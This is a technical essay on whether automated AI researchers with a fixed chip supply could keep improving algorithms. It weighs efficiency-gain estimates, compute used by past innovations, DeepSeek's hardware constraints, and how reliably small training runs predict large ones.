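Chinchilla scaling would have been harder to find. It replaced a 2020 rule that worked about equally well at the model sizes tested at the time and did worse only in much larger runs. Later researchers attributed the 2020 rule's error partly to the small size of the models and partly to flaws in the analysis, such as not counting some of the parameters. More careful work could have corrected those flaws without more chips.

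This weakens Forethought's historical argument. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, it isn't evidence that research continued at full speed with fewer large experiments. In the *Notes*, Forethought itself calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, compared with every 7 months as compute actually grew. Nearly all of that slower progress also came from the transformer, a one-time discovery.

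A company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore improve its algorithms more slowly than the record suggests. But Forethought adds that the company would be working at a much larger scale than past researchers did, and there may be many improvements at that scale that nobody could have found before.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Two recent estimates are higher than the older one, which corresponds to about a threefold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its main estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, though another statistical method gave 20-fold. Epoch AI's February 2026 review estimates about tenfold when post-training is included.

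A later estimate, from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), relies on experiments instead. Patel and Han trained small models with publicly known methods and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found a gain of only 1.57 times a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, public methods and data | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
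| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to larger scales | 2.1 times | not given as a yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark results, mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Estimates from small training runs miss gains that appear only at scale, and estimates based on public methods exclude what companies keep secret. The higher estimates rely on guesses about how much compute companies used. Some statistical methods also assume that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI notes that correcting this assumption could reduce one earlier estimate by almost a factor of ten.

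These differences greatly change the estimated threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts it at 15%, assuming a threefold gain each year. With a tenfold gain and no other changes, the threshold would be about 7%. That is below the rough estimate of 9% for current AI, so progress would already be accelerating by itself. With Patel and Han's figure, the threshold would be about 37%. The 7% threshold also depends on crediting research with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which is why Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion less likely despite its high estimate of the pace of progress.

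Patel and Han also separated the effects of data and model design. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. This is fairly encouraging for research with little compute, since automated researchers could test many datasets by training small models on them. However, careful filtering may help small models most. Large models have the capacity to learn from much messier text, so the best dataset in a small run might not be the best in a large one.

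### Labor and compute rose together

In the CES function, tripling both labor and compute triples research effort whatever the elasticity is. Years in which the two grow at similar rates therefore provide almost no evidence about how easily one replaces the other, and companies' staff and chips have grown at roughly similar rates. To the extent that the mix changed, companies moved toward more compute per person. Automated research on a fixed supply of chips would instead greatly increase labor relative to compute, a shift that no leading company has yet made.

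Whitfill and Wu also treat all workers as equally skilled, and their data end before AI did much of the research. More recent data may be more informative. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But the company chose this shift toward AI labor as its models were improving, and it has not published what happened to its experiments, so outsiders can't separate the effect of more labor from the effect of better labor.

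## Discoveries made with little compute

Universities and small research groups have long had far more thinking time per chip than the leading companies, so their record gives some idea of what automated researchers could discover with a fixed supply of chips.

### Thirty-six innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett included them regardless of how often other researchers had cited them. For each innovation, he estimated how many arithmetic operations the original paper's experiments took, mostly by adding up the compute for every model in the paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where he could find it.

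Some famous methods took very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10^19 operations. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could do that in a little over a day at 40% of its top speed. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

Barnett then considered hypothetical limits on compute. About half of these innovations would have been possible with the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about 2 × 10^21 operations, or a week on eight H100s. About half would also have been possible if the hardware had been limited to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

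The half that fits within GPT-2's compute is mostly the older half. Sorting Barnett's entries by date gives this:

| Date of innovation | Number | Within GPT-2's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. This could mean that ideas that need little compute are running out, or that researchers ran bigger experiments because they had more chips. Barnett stresses that the figures show how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed.

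The kind of innovation matters too. Thirteen of the 36 are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations, such as better methods for spreading a model across many chips. Twelve of these fit within GPT-2's compute. Of the other 23, which change the model, its data or its training, only nine fit within that compute.

The result for hardware is probably too optimistic because the innovations missing from it are mostly compute-heavy. Of the thirteen with no hardware figure, twelve took more operations than GPT-2.

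A leading company with a fixed supply of chips would face a much looser limit than any of these. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 operations, again excluding the negligible cases. A company with 100,000 H100s could do that many in about seven hours, or more than 1,200 times a year if it used its chips for nothing else. Even if only one project in a hundred succeeded, it would produce about a dozen such innovations a year. This is encouraging for reorganization, provided the original experiments account for most of the compute needed.

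### Who proved the methods at scale

Discoveries often take more than a little compute, because somebody also has to show that the method works in a large model. The compute needed for this varies greatly between methods.

FlashAttention, which a Stanford-led team published in 2022, took little compute to test. The paper's experiments used about 6 × 10^20 operations. In a transformer, attention compares each token with the others, producing a very large table of numbers. FlashAttention works through this table in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory, which avoids most of the slow transfers to and from the rest of its memory. The output is the same as that of ordinary attention apart from rounding, so nobody had to train a large model to check whether the method made results worse. Barnett lists it among the innovations behind Llama 3.

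It is harder to prove that an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, works well, because changing it can affect the whole course of training. Researchers at the University of Freiburg developed AdamW in 2017 using only about 2 × 10^19 operations. Companies then used it to train ever larger models, including both that Barnett studied. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed a newer optimizer, Muon, on small language models in 2024. The next year, researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, found that it needed adjustments to work well on larger ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) then reported using it to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

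Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a post-training method, so it isn't on Barnett's list. Stanford researchers introduced it in 2023 to train a model on pairs of answers that people had compared. It replaces a separate scoring model and a round of reinforcement learning with a single formula. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Meta later used it in Llama 3. But the Stanford group started from models that others had pretrained, so the discovery required more compute in total than its experiments used.

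Training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, shows how much more compute an idea can need as it moves from early studies to a frontier model. By Barnett's estimates, a 2022 study from the British chip company Graphcore used about 5.5 × 10^21 operations, and a Microsoft study a year later used 20 times more. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek then tested its own version on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%, and DeepSeek became the first developer of a large open model to use the method when it trained V3, which took roughly 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

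Sometimes the larger test fails. Hyper-connections widen the channel that carries information from one layer of a model to the next. They had improved performance in earlier work, but when DeepSeek stacked many layers, training often became unstable. The engineers fixed this by constraining the numbers that mix the channel's parts so that they could not amplify the signal. A person or an AI system could work out the mathematics of this fix on paper, but discovering that the original design needed a fix took compute.

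Automated researchers could make many discoveries with small experiments but still need large ones to find out which were real. Exact reimplementations like FlashAttention mostly don't have this problem.

### Universities and missing failures

Barnett attributes seven of the 36 innovations to academic researchers. Five of the seven took little compute, and FlashAttention is the most recent of those five. The other two came later. One is a method for splitting long texts across chips, which its developers tested on hardware as fast as about 400 H100s. The other is a method of finishing training on high-quality data, which took more than 10^23 operations.

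*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models. Academics had also shifted toward using open models that companies had already trained. So researchers short of compute do change direction, but partly toward work that depends on someone else's large training runs. The paper predicts that universities will play a smaller part in advancing the models themselves.

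Companies also made many of the discoveries that took little compute. The transformer came from Google, whose researchers trained it on eight chips but could have used far more. Researchers who work alongside large experiments know what tends to fail in them, so their small experiments differ from those done in a place where all experiments are small.

Any list of successful methods also leaves out the failures. *DeepLoop* (2026), which proposes a way to train models that reuse the same layers several times, is a rare paper that reports the compute used for experiments it left out. Its published language-model experiments took about 3,700 hours of chip time, and exploratory and other unreported experiments took another 7,000. The whole project therefore used almost three times as much compute as the published experiments alone, even though it succeeded. Nobody knows how many low-compute projects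 failed for each success like FlashAttention.

Barnett's list also excludes closed models, post-training research, and the earlier research on which each innovation built. Most of these omissions make discoveries look as if they needed less compute than they did. An exception is post-training research, which may have needed less compute than pretraining research did.

### DeepSeek under export controls

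DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that did well with limited hardware. American export controls kept Nvidia's fastest chips out of China, so DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 whose connections to neighboring chips run at less than half the speed. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, because the chips would have had to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek also spread V3's experts, the many small networks in a mixture-of-experts model, across eight machines and let each token use at most four of those machines, which reduced traffic over the slowest links.

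These choices show that scarce compute influenced DeepSeek's engineering. The evidence that scarcity led to its broader ideas is weaker. The mixture-of-experts design and compressed working memory save a great deal of compute, and V3 needs about a tenth as many operations per token as the largest Llama 3 model. But these designs would appeal to any company that wants to serve customers cheaply. Fortune (2026) rightly says only that export controls may have helped Chinese companies learn to work with scarce processing power.

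DeepSeek also had much more compute than is often assumed. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. The final run alone used almost 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. Five of the innovations on Barnett's list came from DeepSeek. The experiments behind four of them were not small relative to DeepSeek's resources, since each took between 2% and 5% as much compute as the final run.

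Chinese companies as a group have also had more chips than the rules allow. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be 750,000 to a million chips at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, though the estimate doesn't show how many DeepSeek could use.

DeepSeek's methods seem to have partly made up for its shortage of compute. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its best model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. If DeepSeek had a tenth of its rivals' training compute and equally good methods, it would be about eight months behind, given that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve about sixfold. With that much compute, a lag of three to six months would mean that DeepSeek got two to four times as much out of its compute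 as its rivals did.

But some of that advantage may come from copying stronger models rather than from its own discoveries. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) identifies distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, as the most promising way for a compute-poor company to catch up. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could bring such a company close to the frontier with several times less compute, enough to account for DeepSeek's whole advantage in the calculation above. It doubts that compute-poor companies invent better methods faster than their rivals, since compute-rich companies developed modern transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Automated researchers at a frontier company would have no stronger model to copy, so they could rely only on their own discoveries.

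DeepSeek would have preferred access to the banned chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive that the problem was the bans on chips, not money.

### When research labor becomes cheap

Economists would expect a company to change its research when prices change, even if nobody makes chips harder to get. Take two invented projects that both make training more efficient:

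| Project | Labor | Compute | Efficiency gain | Cost per percentage point | Same, with labor ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model design | $1 million | $9 million | 20% | $500,000 | $455,000 |
| New post-training method | $4 million | $1 million | 8% | $625,000 | $175,000 |

At first, the new model design costs less per point. Once labor is ten times cheaper, the post-training method costs less than half as much per point as the new design. When labor is practically free and the supply of chips is fixed, only the gain per unit of compute matters, and the post-training method's gain is 3.6 times as large. The company has switched projects without finding a new way to do either one. An elasticity measured for a single project would miss this kind of reorganization.

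Companies can also look for new methods that suit the new prices. Acemoglu describes two forces that shape such searches. For a company rich in AI labor, high prices would favor cheaper experiments, and a large market would favor work that needs few experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they don't settle which force would be stronger.

The *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that many post-training improvements came mainly from clever researchers thinking of new tricks, without large experiments. This was truer when post-training was small, but reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of compute. Barnett notes that the difference in cost between pretraining and post-training research may not last.

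AI labor also needs chips, so buying more chips doesn't make it cheaper relative to experiments. Its relative cost falls only if the cost of running a model falls faster than the cost of testing an idea. DeepSeek has put a lot of effort into making models cheaper to run. With a million tokens of text in memory, its larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per new token as the previous model did. The successor described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) nearly halves the computation needed to read new text, which matters for agents that read long histories of their own work. Research like this lowers the cost of AI labor, which strengthens the incentive to choose projects that require mostly reasoning and few experiments.

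### Why the shift might not last

The best ideas that need little compute may run out. In the invented example, the post-training method remains the better choice only while each project yields more than about 3 percentage points. Below that, the company would return to new model designs and to waiting for large experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It can happen when some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, if software already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, better software can at most double that speed. Many of the exact reimplementations on Barnett's list have such a ceiling, and these reimplementations are the discoveries that can most easily still be made under a compute limit.

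A spurt can also end because Amdahl's law applies to compute as well as to time. If training has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Abundant labor could exhaust the gains in the compute-light part quite quickly, and the compute-heavy part would then limit the pace.

Gains from small experiments may also be modest. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* trained small models to test improvements that should help at any scale, and found that together they could make training up to 3.5 times more efficient. That is about one year of progress at the older estimate of a threefold gain per year. A company that looked only at small models could underrate improvements whose benefits grow with scale.

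A discovery made with little compute can usually be copied with little compute. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Rivals also copied reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Copying doesn't slow the field directly, because it spreads progress. But it gives companies less reason to invest in ideas that any rival with capable agents could check in an afternoon, and more reason to invest in large experiments that few others can afford.

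These forces would probably slow the move toward compute-light research without stopping it. There is no reason to think people have already found most of the ideas that need little compute, since researchers were expensive and had many other things to do. Forethought is right that only one such direction needs to lead to major progress, but there is no historical example of one that did so without large training runs at some point.

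### What companies and agents chose in 2026

Companies short of compute have recently responded in several ways, including by changing research direction. Z.AI, a Chinese company, missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It instead released an improved model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger. This appears to be a successful change of direction, although the delay came partly from American companies' defenses against distillation, and Z.AI still plans to release the larger model.

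The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot has skilled researchers and capable AI models, but apparently doesn't expect them to make up for the loss. The forecast covers the time needed to train and release models as well as to invent methods, so it doesn't show that discoveries would slow by half.

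A company can also free up compute by limiting its customers' use. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that DeepSeek limited free users' conversations in November. Leading companies have mostly wanted more chips, and Albergotti (2026) found in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several worried that they had bought too few. A company has less reason to redesign its research as long as it can buy chips or move them from other uses.

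There is less evidence about which research projects AI agents choose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for research, let alone which projects it goes to. It expects AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models faster to run, and less with new model designs. Such checks usually need little experiment compute, so agents may end up doing more low-compute work simply because they do better at it.

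*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives one of the few detailed budgets, for a biology project in which agents spent a month improving models of cells under human direction. The project cost $7,703, of which $4,040 paid for 2,020 hours of chip time and about $3,340 for the agents' use of DeepSeek models. Because people steered the project, the budget doesn't show how agents would choose to spend money on their own. At these prices, free use of the DeepSeek models would have cut the total cost by less than half, and any larger saving would have required fewer or smaller experiments.

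## Tests of small training runs as substitutes for large ones

The most direct way to shrink an experiment is to train a small model in place of a large one. Whitfill and Wu use a single number, x, for how well this works, but tests of small runs suggest that x depends heavily on the question being studied. Researchers can find a good learning rate for a large run with runs thousands of times smaller, and can forecast its loss with runs hundreds of times smaller. Small runs are less reliable for choosing between methods or datasets, and they may provide no information about abilities that small models lack.

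### Forecasting the loss of a large run

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form of scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite text.

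To fit the formula, researchers train models of several sizes on different amounts of text, record the final losses, and find the values of E, A, B, a and b that best match them. They then forecast a large run's loss by putting its N and D into the formula. Training takes about 6ND operations, so they can also calculate the best way to divide a given amount of compute, C, between model size and text. With the best division, the excess loss, L − E, is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times as much compute removes 29% of the excess loss.

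Small errors in the exponent matter a great deal when a forecast extends far beyond the pilot runs. Suppose that E is 1.5, a pilot run has a loss of 3.6, and the planned run will use 1,000 times as much compute. With an exponent of −0.15, the forecast is a loss of 2.25. With −0.14, it is 2.30, and reaching 2.25 would take about 1.6 times as much compute as planned. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that this kind of uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. The formula may also have the wrong shape. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that another formula, Farseer, fits measured losses significantly better.

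Forecasts have nevertheless worked well in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss, and its success rate on some programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Marin, an open project for training language models, has since published forecasts in advance. Its *About Delphi* reports that the team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the full run. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At that rate, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to a difference of about 4% in compute.

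Marin then preregistered the loss for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters as well. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower, which was good for Marin but still a forecasting error.

Researchers can also update a forecast once the large run has started. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 earlier Delphi runs to predict the loss curves of seven larger ones. Adding the first 20% of each larger run's curve cut the average error over the rest by 56%, but improved the forecast for only four of the seven runs. If such forecasts were reliable, a company could abandon a disappointing run after using a fifth of its compute.

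The pilot runs can be small if researchers tune them well. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With four randomly chosen combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. But beyond about a tenfold increase in size, forecasts from different samples of runs diverged, mainly because runs of small models provide little information about E, the loss that would remain however large the model.

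Each of these forecasts covers one recipe at different sizes. To find out whether another recipe would do better, researchers must do a second set of runs, and both sets need good hyperparameters.

### Tuning on a small model

Trying 256 learning rates on a model that takes months to train is impractical, so developers want hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning hyperparameters on a small model and reusing them on a large one. Under standard settings, however, the best learning rate changes as models get wider.

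The reason is that changes to a layer's weights add up across its inputs. In a layer that takes in d numbers, each output is the sum of d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At every step, the AdamW optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. Each move is meant to push the output in the direction that reduces the loss, so the effects add up instead of canceling, and the output changes by roughly the learning rate times d.

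Suppose the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.004, and each training step then changes an output by about 1. At a width of 4,096, the same learning rate would change it by about 16, which could easily make training unstable. Dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.00025, brings the change back to about 1.

Maximal update parametrization, or µP, applies this reasoning to every layer. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) how to use it to carry settings from small models to much larger ones. Qiu and colleagues derive its rules from one requirement, that each step should change every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. It works as follows:

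1. The random starting weights are independent, so their products partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. Developers therefore make the starting weights in most layers proportional to 1/√d.
2. The final layer starts with smaller weights, proportional to 1/d. During training, its inputs shift in the direction of its weights, so their effects add up.
3. With AdamW, developers make the learning rate in hidden layers proportional to 1/d. Other optimizers need other rules. Muon already controls the overall size of its updates, so its learning rate for square hidden layers stays the same.
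4. Developers search for the best base learning rate on a narrow model, then use these rules to set the values for the wide one.

Qiu and colleagues found that learning rates tuned at a width of 256 stayed nearly optimal at widths up to 2,048 when they trained larger models on proportionally more text. They recommend caution beyond a tenfold increase in width (roughly a hundredfold increase in parameters) because a larger study found that µP could set the learning rate considerably too high.

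µP alone doesn't handle depth. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so deeper models make more additions. A method called CompleteP divides each addition by the number of layers and adjusts the learning rate to match. *Don't be lazy* (2025) reports that with this change the best learning rate and starting weights stayed stable from 2 to 128 layers, whereas they shifted under both standard settings and µP.

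*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to training length and batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. It finds that developers need to rescale the best settings for a short run to get the best settings for a long one.

Settings chosen on a small model don't have to be exactly right for a large one, since larger models perform well across a wider range of settings. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, the share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Small runs also take far less compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, a run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, so trying 256 settings at the smaller size takes 0.4% of the compute of one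 larger run.

Human researchers have thus already removed much of this bottleneck step with a theory of how training changes with size. The theory took a lot of thought and fairly little compute to develop.

### Optimizers that seemed to stop helping

Comparing two methods is harder than tuning one, because a poorly tuned baseline can make its rival look better than it is. Developers have often claimed that their new optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped.

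Many of the claimed gains came from weak baselines. In one widely copied AdamW recipe, adjusting the learning rate alone doubled the training speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. They also found that using shorter runs to save compute can give misleading rankings. Some optimizers swapped places late in training, as the learning rate fell, and Muon's lead over some rivals disappeared when models trained on more text.

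Qiu and colleagues found that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They scaled the learning rate with µP and made weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step, proportional to 1/width. When they left both settings unscaled, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen's team had predicted the settings for its largest models from smaller ones and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Some of the apparent decline in Muon's advantage in that team's tests may therefore have come from poor settings for Muon, which would make the decline weaker evidence that small runs mislead.

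*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, which keeps more of the gain by holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, it raised Muon's advantage over AdamW from about 10% to between 20 and 30%. It also made tuning easier to transfer, because the best learning rate varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the widths and depths tested, compared with two to four for ordinary AdamW and Muon. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hyperball and Muon ended with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW model, though the team chose the settings for both by hand.

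Companies have adopted Muon for much larger models. Besides DeepSeek-V4, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) provides a controlled comparison, which adoption does not, but for a different kind of model, one that learns to generate images or video by removing noise. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in the same number of steps at all four sizes, from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in clock time.

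Poor tuning can also hide a real effect behind a larger false one. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that about 90% of the advantage of a new weight-decay rule for Muon in small models disappeared once the old rule was equally well tuned. But the remaining advantage grew from 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active parameters increased eightfold.

Most of the mistakes in this dispute were careless comparisons, which automated researchers could avoid by running many small experiments. It is harder to determine how a small but real advantage changes with size, and doing so requires runs at several sizes.

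### A method that wins only at scale

Microsoft's AI division compares methods on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size. Its report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) defines a new method's efficiency gain as the compute the old method would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new method used. A gain of 1.3 means the old method would need 30% more compute. The report warns that the benefits of new methods and datasets "often diminish as the compute budget increases," so the company checks how the gain changes along the ladder before adopting a new method or dataset.

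The opposite can happen too. Take an invented example in which method X is the current one, method Y is new, and C is compute measured in units of the smallest run. Their excess losses are:

X: 1.00 × C^−0.10

Y: 1.05 × C^−0.11

Y starts 5% worse but improves slightly faster. The two are equal when C^0.01 = 1.05, which gives C = 1.05^100, or about 130.

| Compute per run | Excess loss of X | Excess loss of Y | Efficiency gain of Y |
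|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.381 | 1.54 |

A researcher who looked only at the smallest run would reject Y, since X reaches the same loss with 39% less compute. But at 10,000 units, X would need 54% more compute than Y.

In a ladder with runs at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, Y would never beat X, but its efficiency gain would rise by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, which suggests that Y will soon overtake X. The ladder uses 111 units for each method, or 222 in total. Comparing the two directly at 10,000 units would use 20,000, about 90 times as much.

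Random variation reduces the amount of compute the ladder saves. Suppose chance moves the excess loss of each run by about 1%. The ladder's forecast of the difference at 10,000 units then has a standard error of about 3%, while the true difference is about 4%. Repeating every run four times would halve the error and raise the compute required to 888 units. A shorter ladder of 1, 3 and 10 units would need about 20 repeats for the same precision but would use only about 580 units. However, its forecast depends on the trend continuing for a thousandfold increase in compute beyond the largest run. Tuning the methods by trying 256 settings for each at the smallest size would add 512 units.

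Researchers also have to know E, because they subtract it from the loss to get excess loss. This mattered when Lourie and colleagues revisited whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep numbers in a steady range, should come before or after each main block. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before, an arrangement called pre-norm. The new experiments trained models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, and used about as much compute as five training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

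Pre-norm did better at the sizes tested. When the fitted laws had separate values of E, post-norm appeared to overtake it at larger sizes, but when they shared one E, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie's team chose pre-norm, partly because post-norm had been harder to tune at every stage. This was sensible, but the team already knew which answer the field had reached, and an automated researcher testing a new idea would not.

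The compute needed for ladders also grows with the number of ideas. If automated researchers proposed 1,000 alternatives to X, testing each of them once at 1, 10 and 100 units would take 111,000 units, about as much as eleven runs of 10,000 units. They could save compute by dropping the ideas that did poorly in the smallest run, but that would eliminate Y. To keep methods like Y without testing everything at larger sizes, they would need another reason to expect an idea to improve with scale, such as a theory of why it works.

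### Choosing training data

Changing the training data raises another problem. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, but this relationship holds only if the models trained on the same data. Researchers who compare datasets therefore usually look at test results, which are noisier than loss.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often researchers could pick the better of two datasets using results from small models. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text datasets, which differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered. They used three random starts for every combination, for a total of 1,050 models, though they stopped many of the repeat runs early. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better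 in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets by training models with 150 million parameters on them. The results correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for larger models about 80% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time, and took about 2% of the larger models' compute. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute, even though a ranking at a single size can't predict that one dataset will overtake another as models get larger. The trends for different datasets often crossed, but it was hard to tell which crossings were real because random variation could easily make two runs on the same data differ by a couple of percentage points.

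An 80% success rate is useful for discarding bad datasets but much less useful for choosing among the best few, which tend to perform similarly. The rate also applies to a fairly short extrapolation. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 used about 5,000 times as much compute as training the largest models in this study.

Better experimental design can improve these results without larger models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, small models often ranked datasets differently from large ones, and choosing a dataset by their results could lead to a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best choice. With learning rates below 0.0001, much lower than anyone would use to train a good model, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings rose above 0.92 for all three model designs tested.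 Automated researchers could look for more techniques like this and check them against large runs that companies have already made.

### Abilities that small models lack

Companies want a low loss only because it helps produce models that can do things. A common way to forecast a test score is to predict the loss and then fit an S-shaped curve that relates loss to score. Marin does something similar for tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. But small models may all fall on the flat bottom of the curve. If every model on a ladder scores 25% on a test with four options, the same as guessing, the ability might appear with ten times as much compute or with ten thousand times as much.

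*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on forecasts of large models' test performance from smaller models. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. OpenAI had met a version of this problem with GPT-4, which did very well on a test called hindsight neglect even though earlier models had done worse as they grew.

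One remedy is to measure something that changes before the score does, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. A small model that never writes a working program may still give a correct one a higher probability than a worse model does. When Magnusson and colleagues switched to this measure, comparisons of small models went from almost useless to about 80% accurate at predicting which dataset would give better results on two programming tests. On two mathematics tests, the predictions remained little better than guesses.

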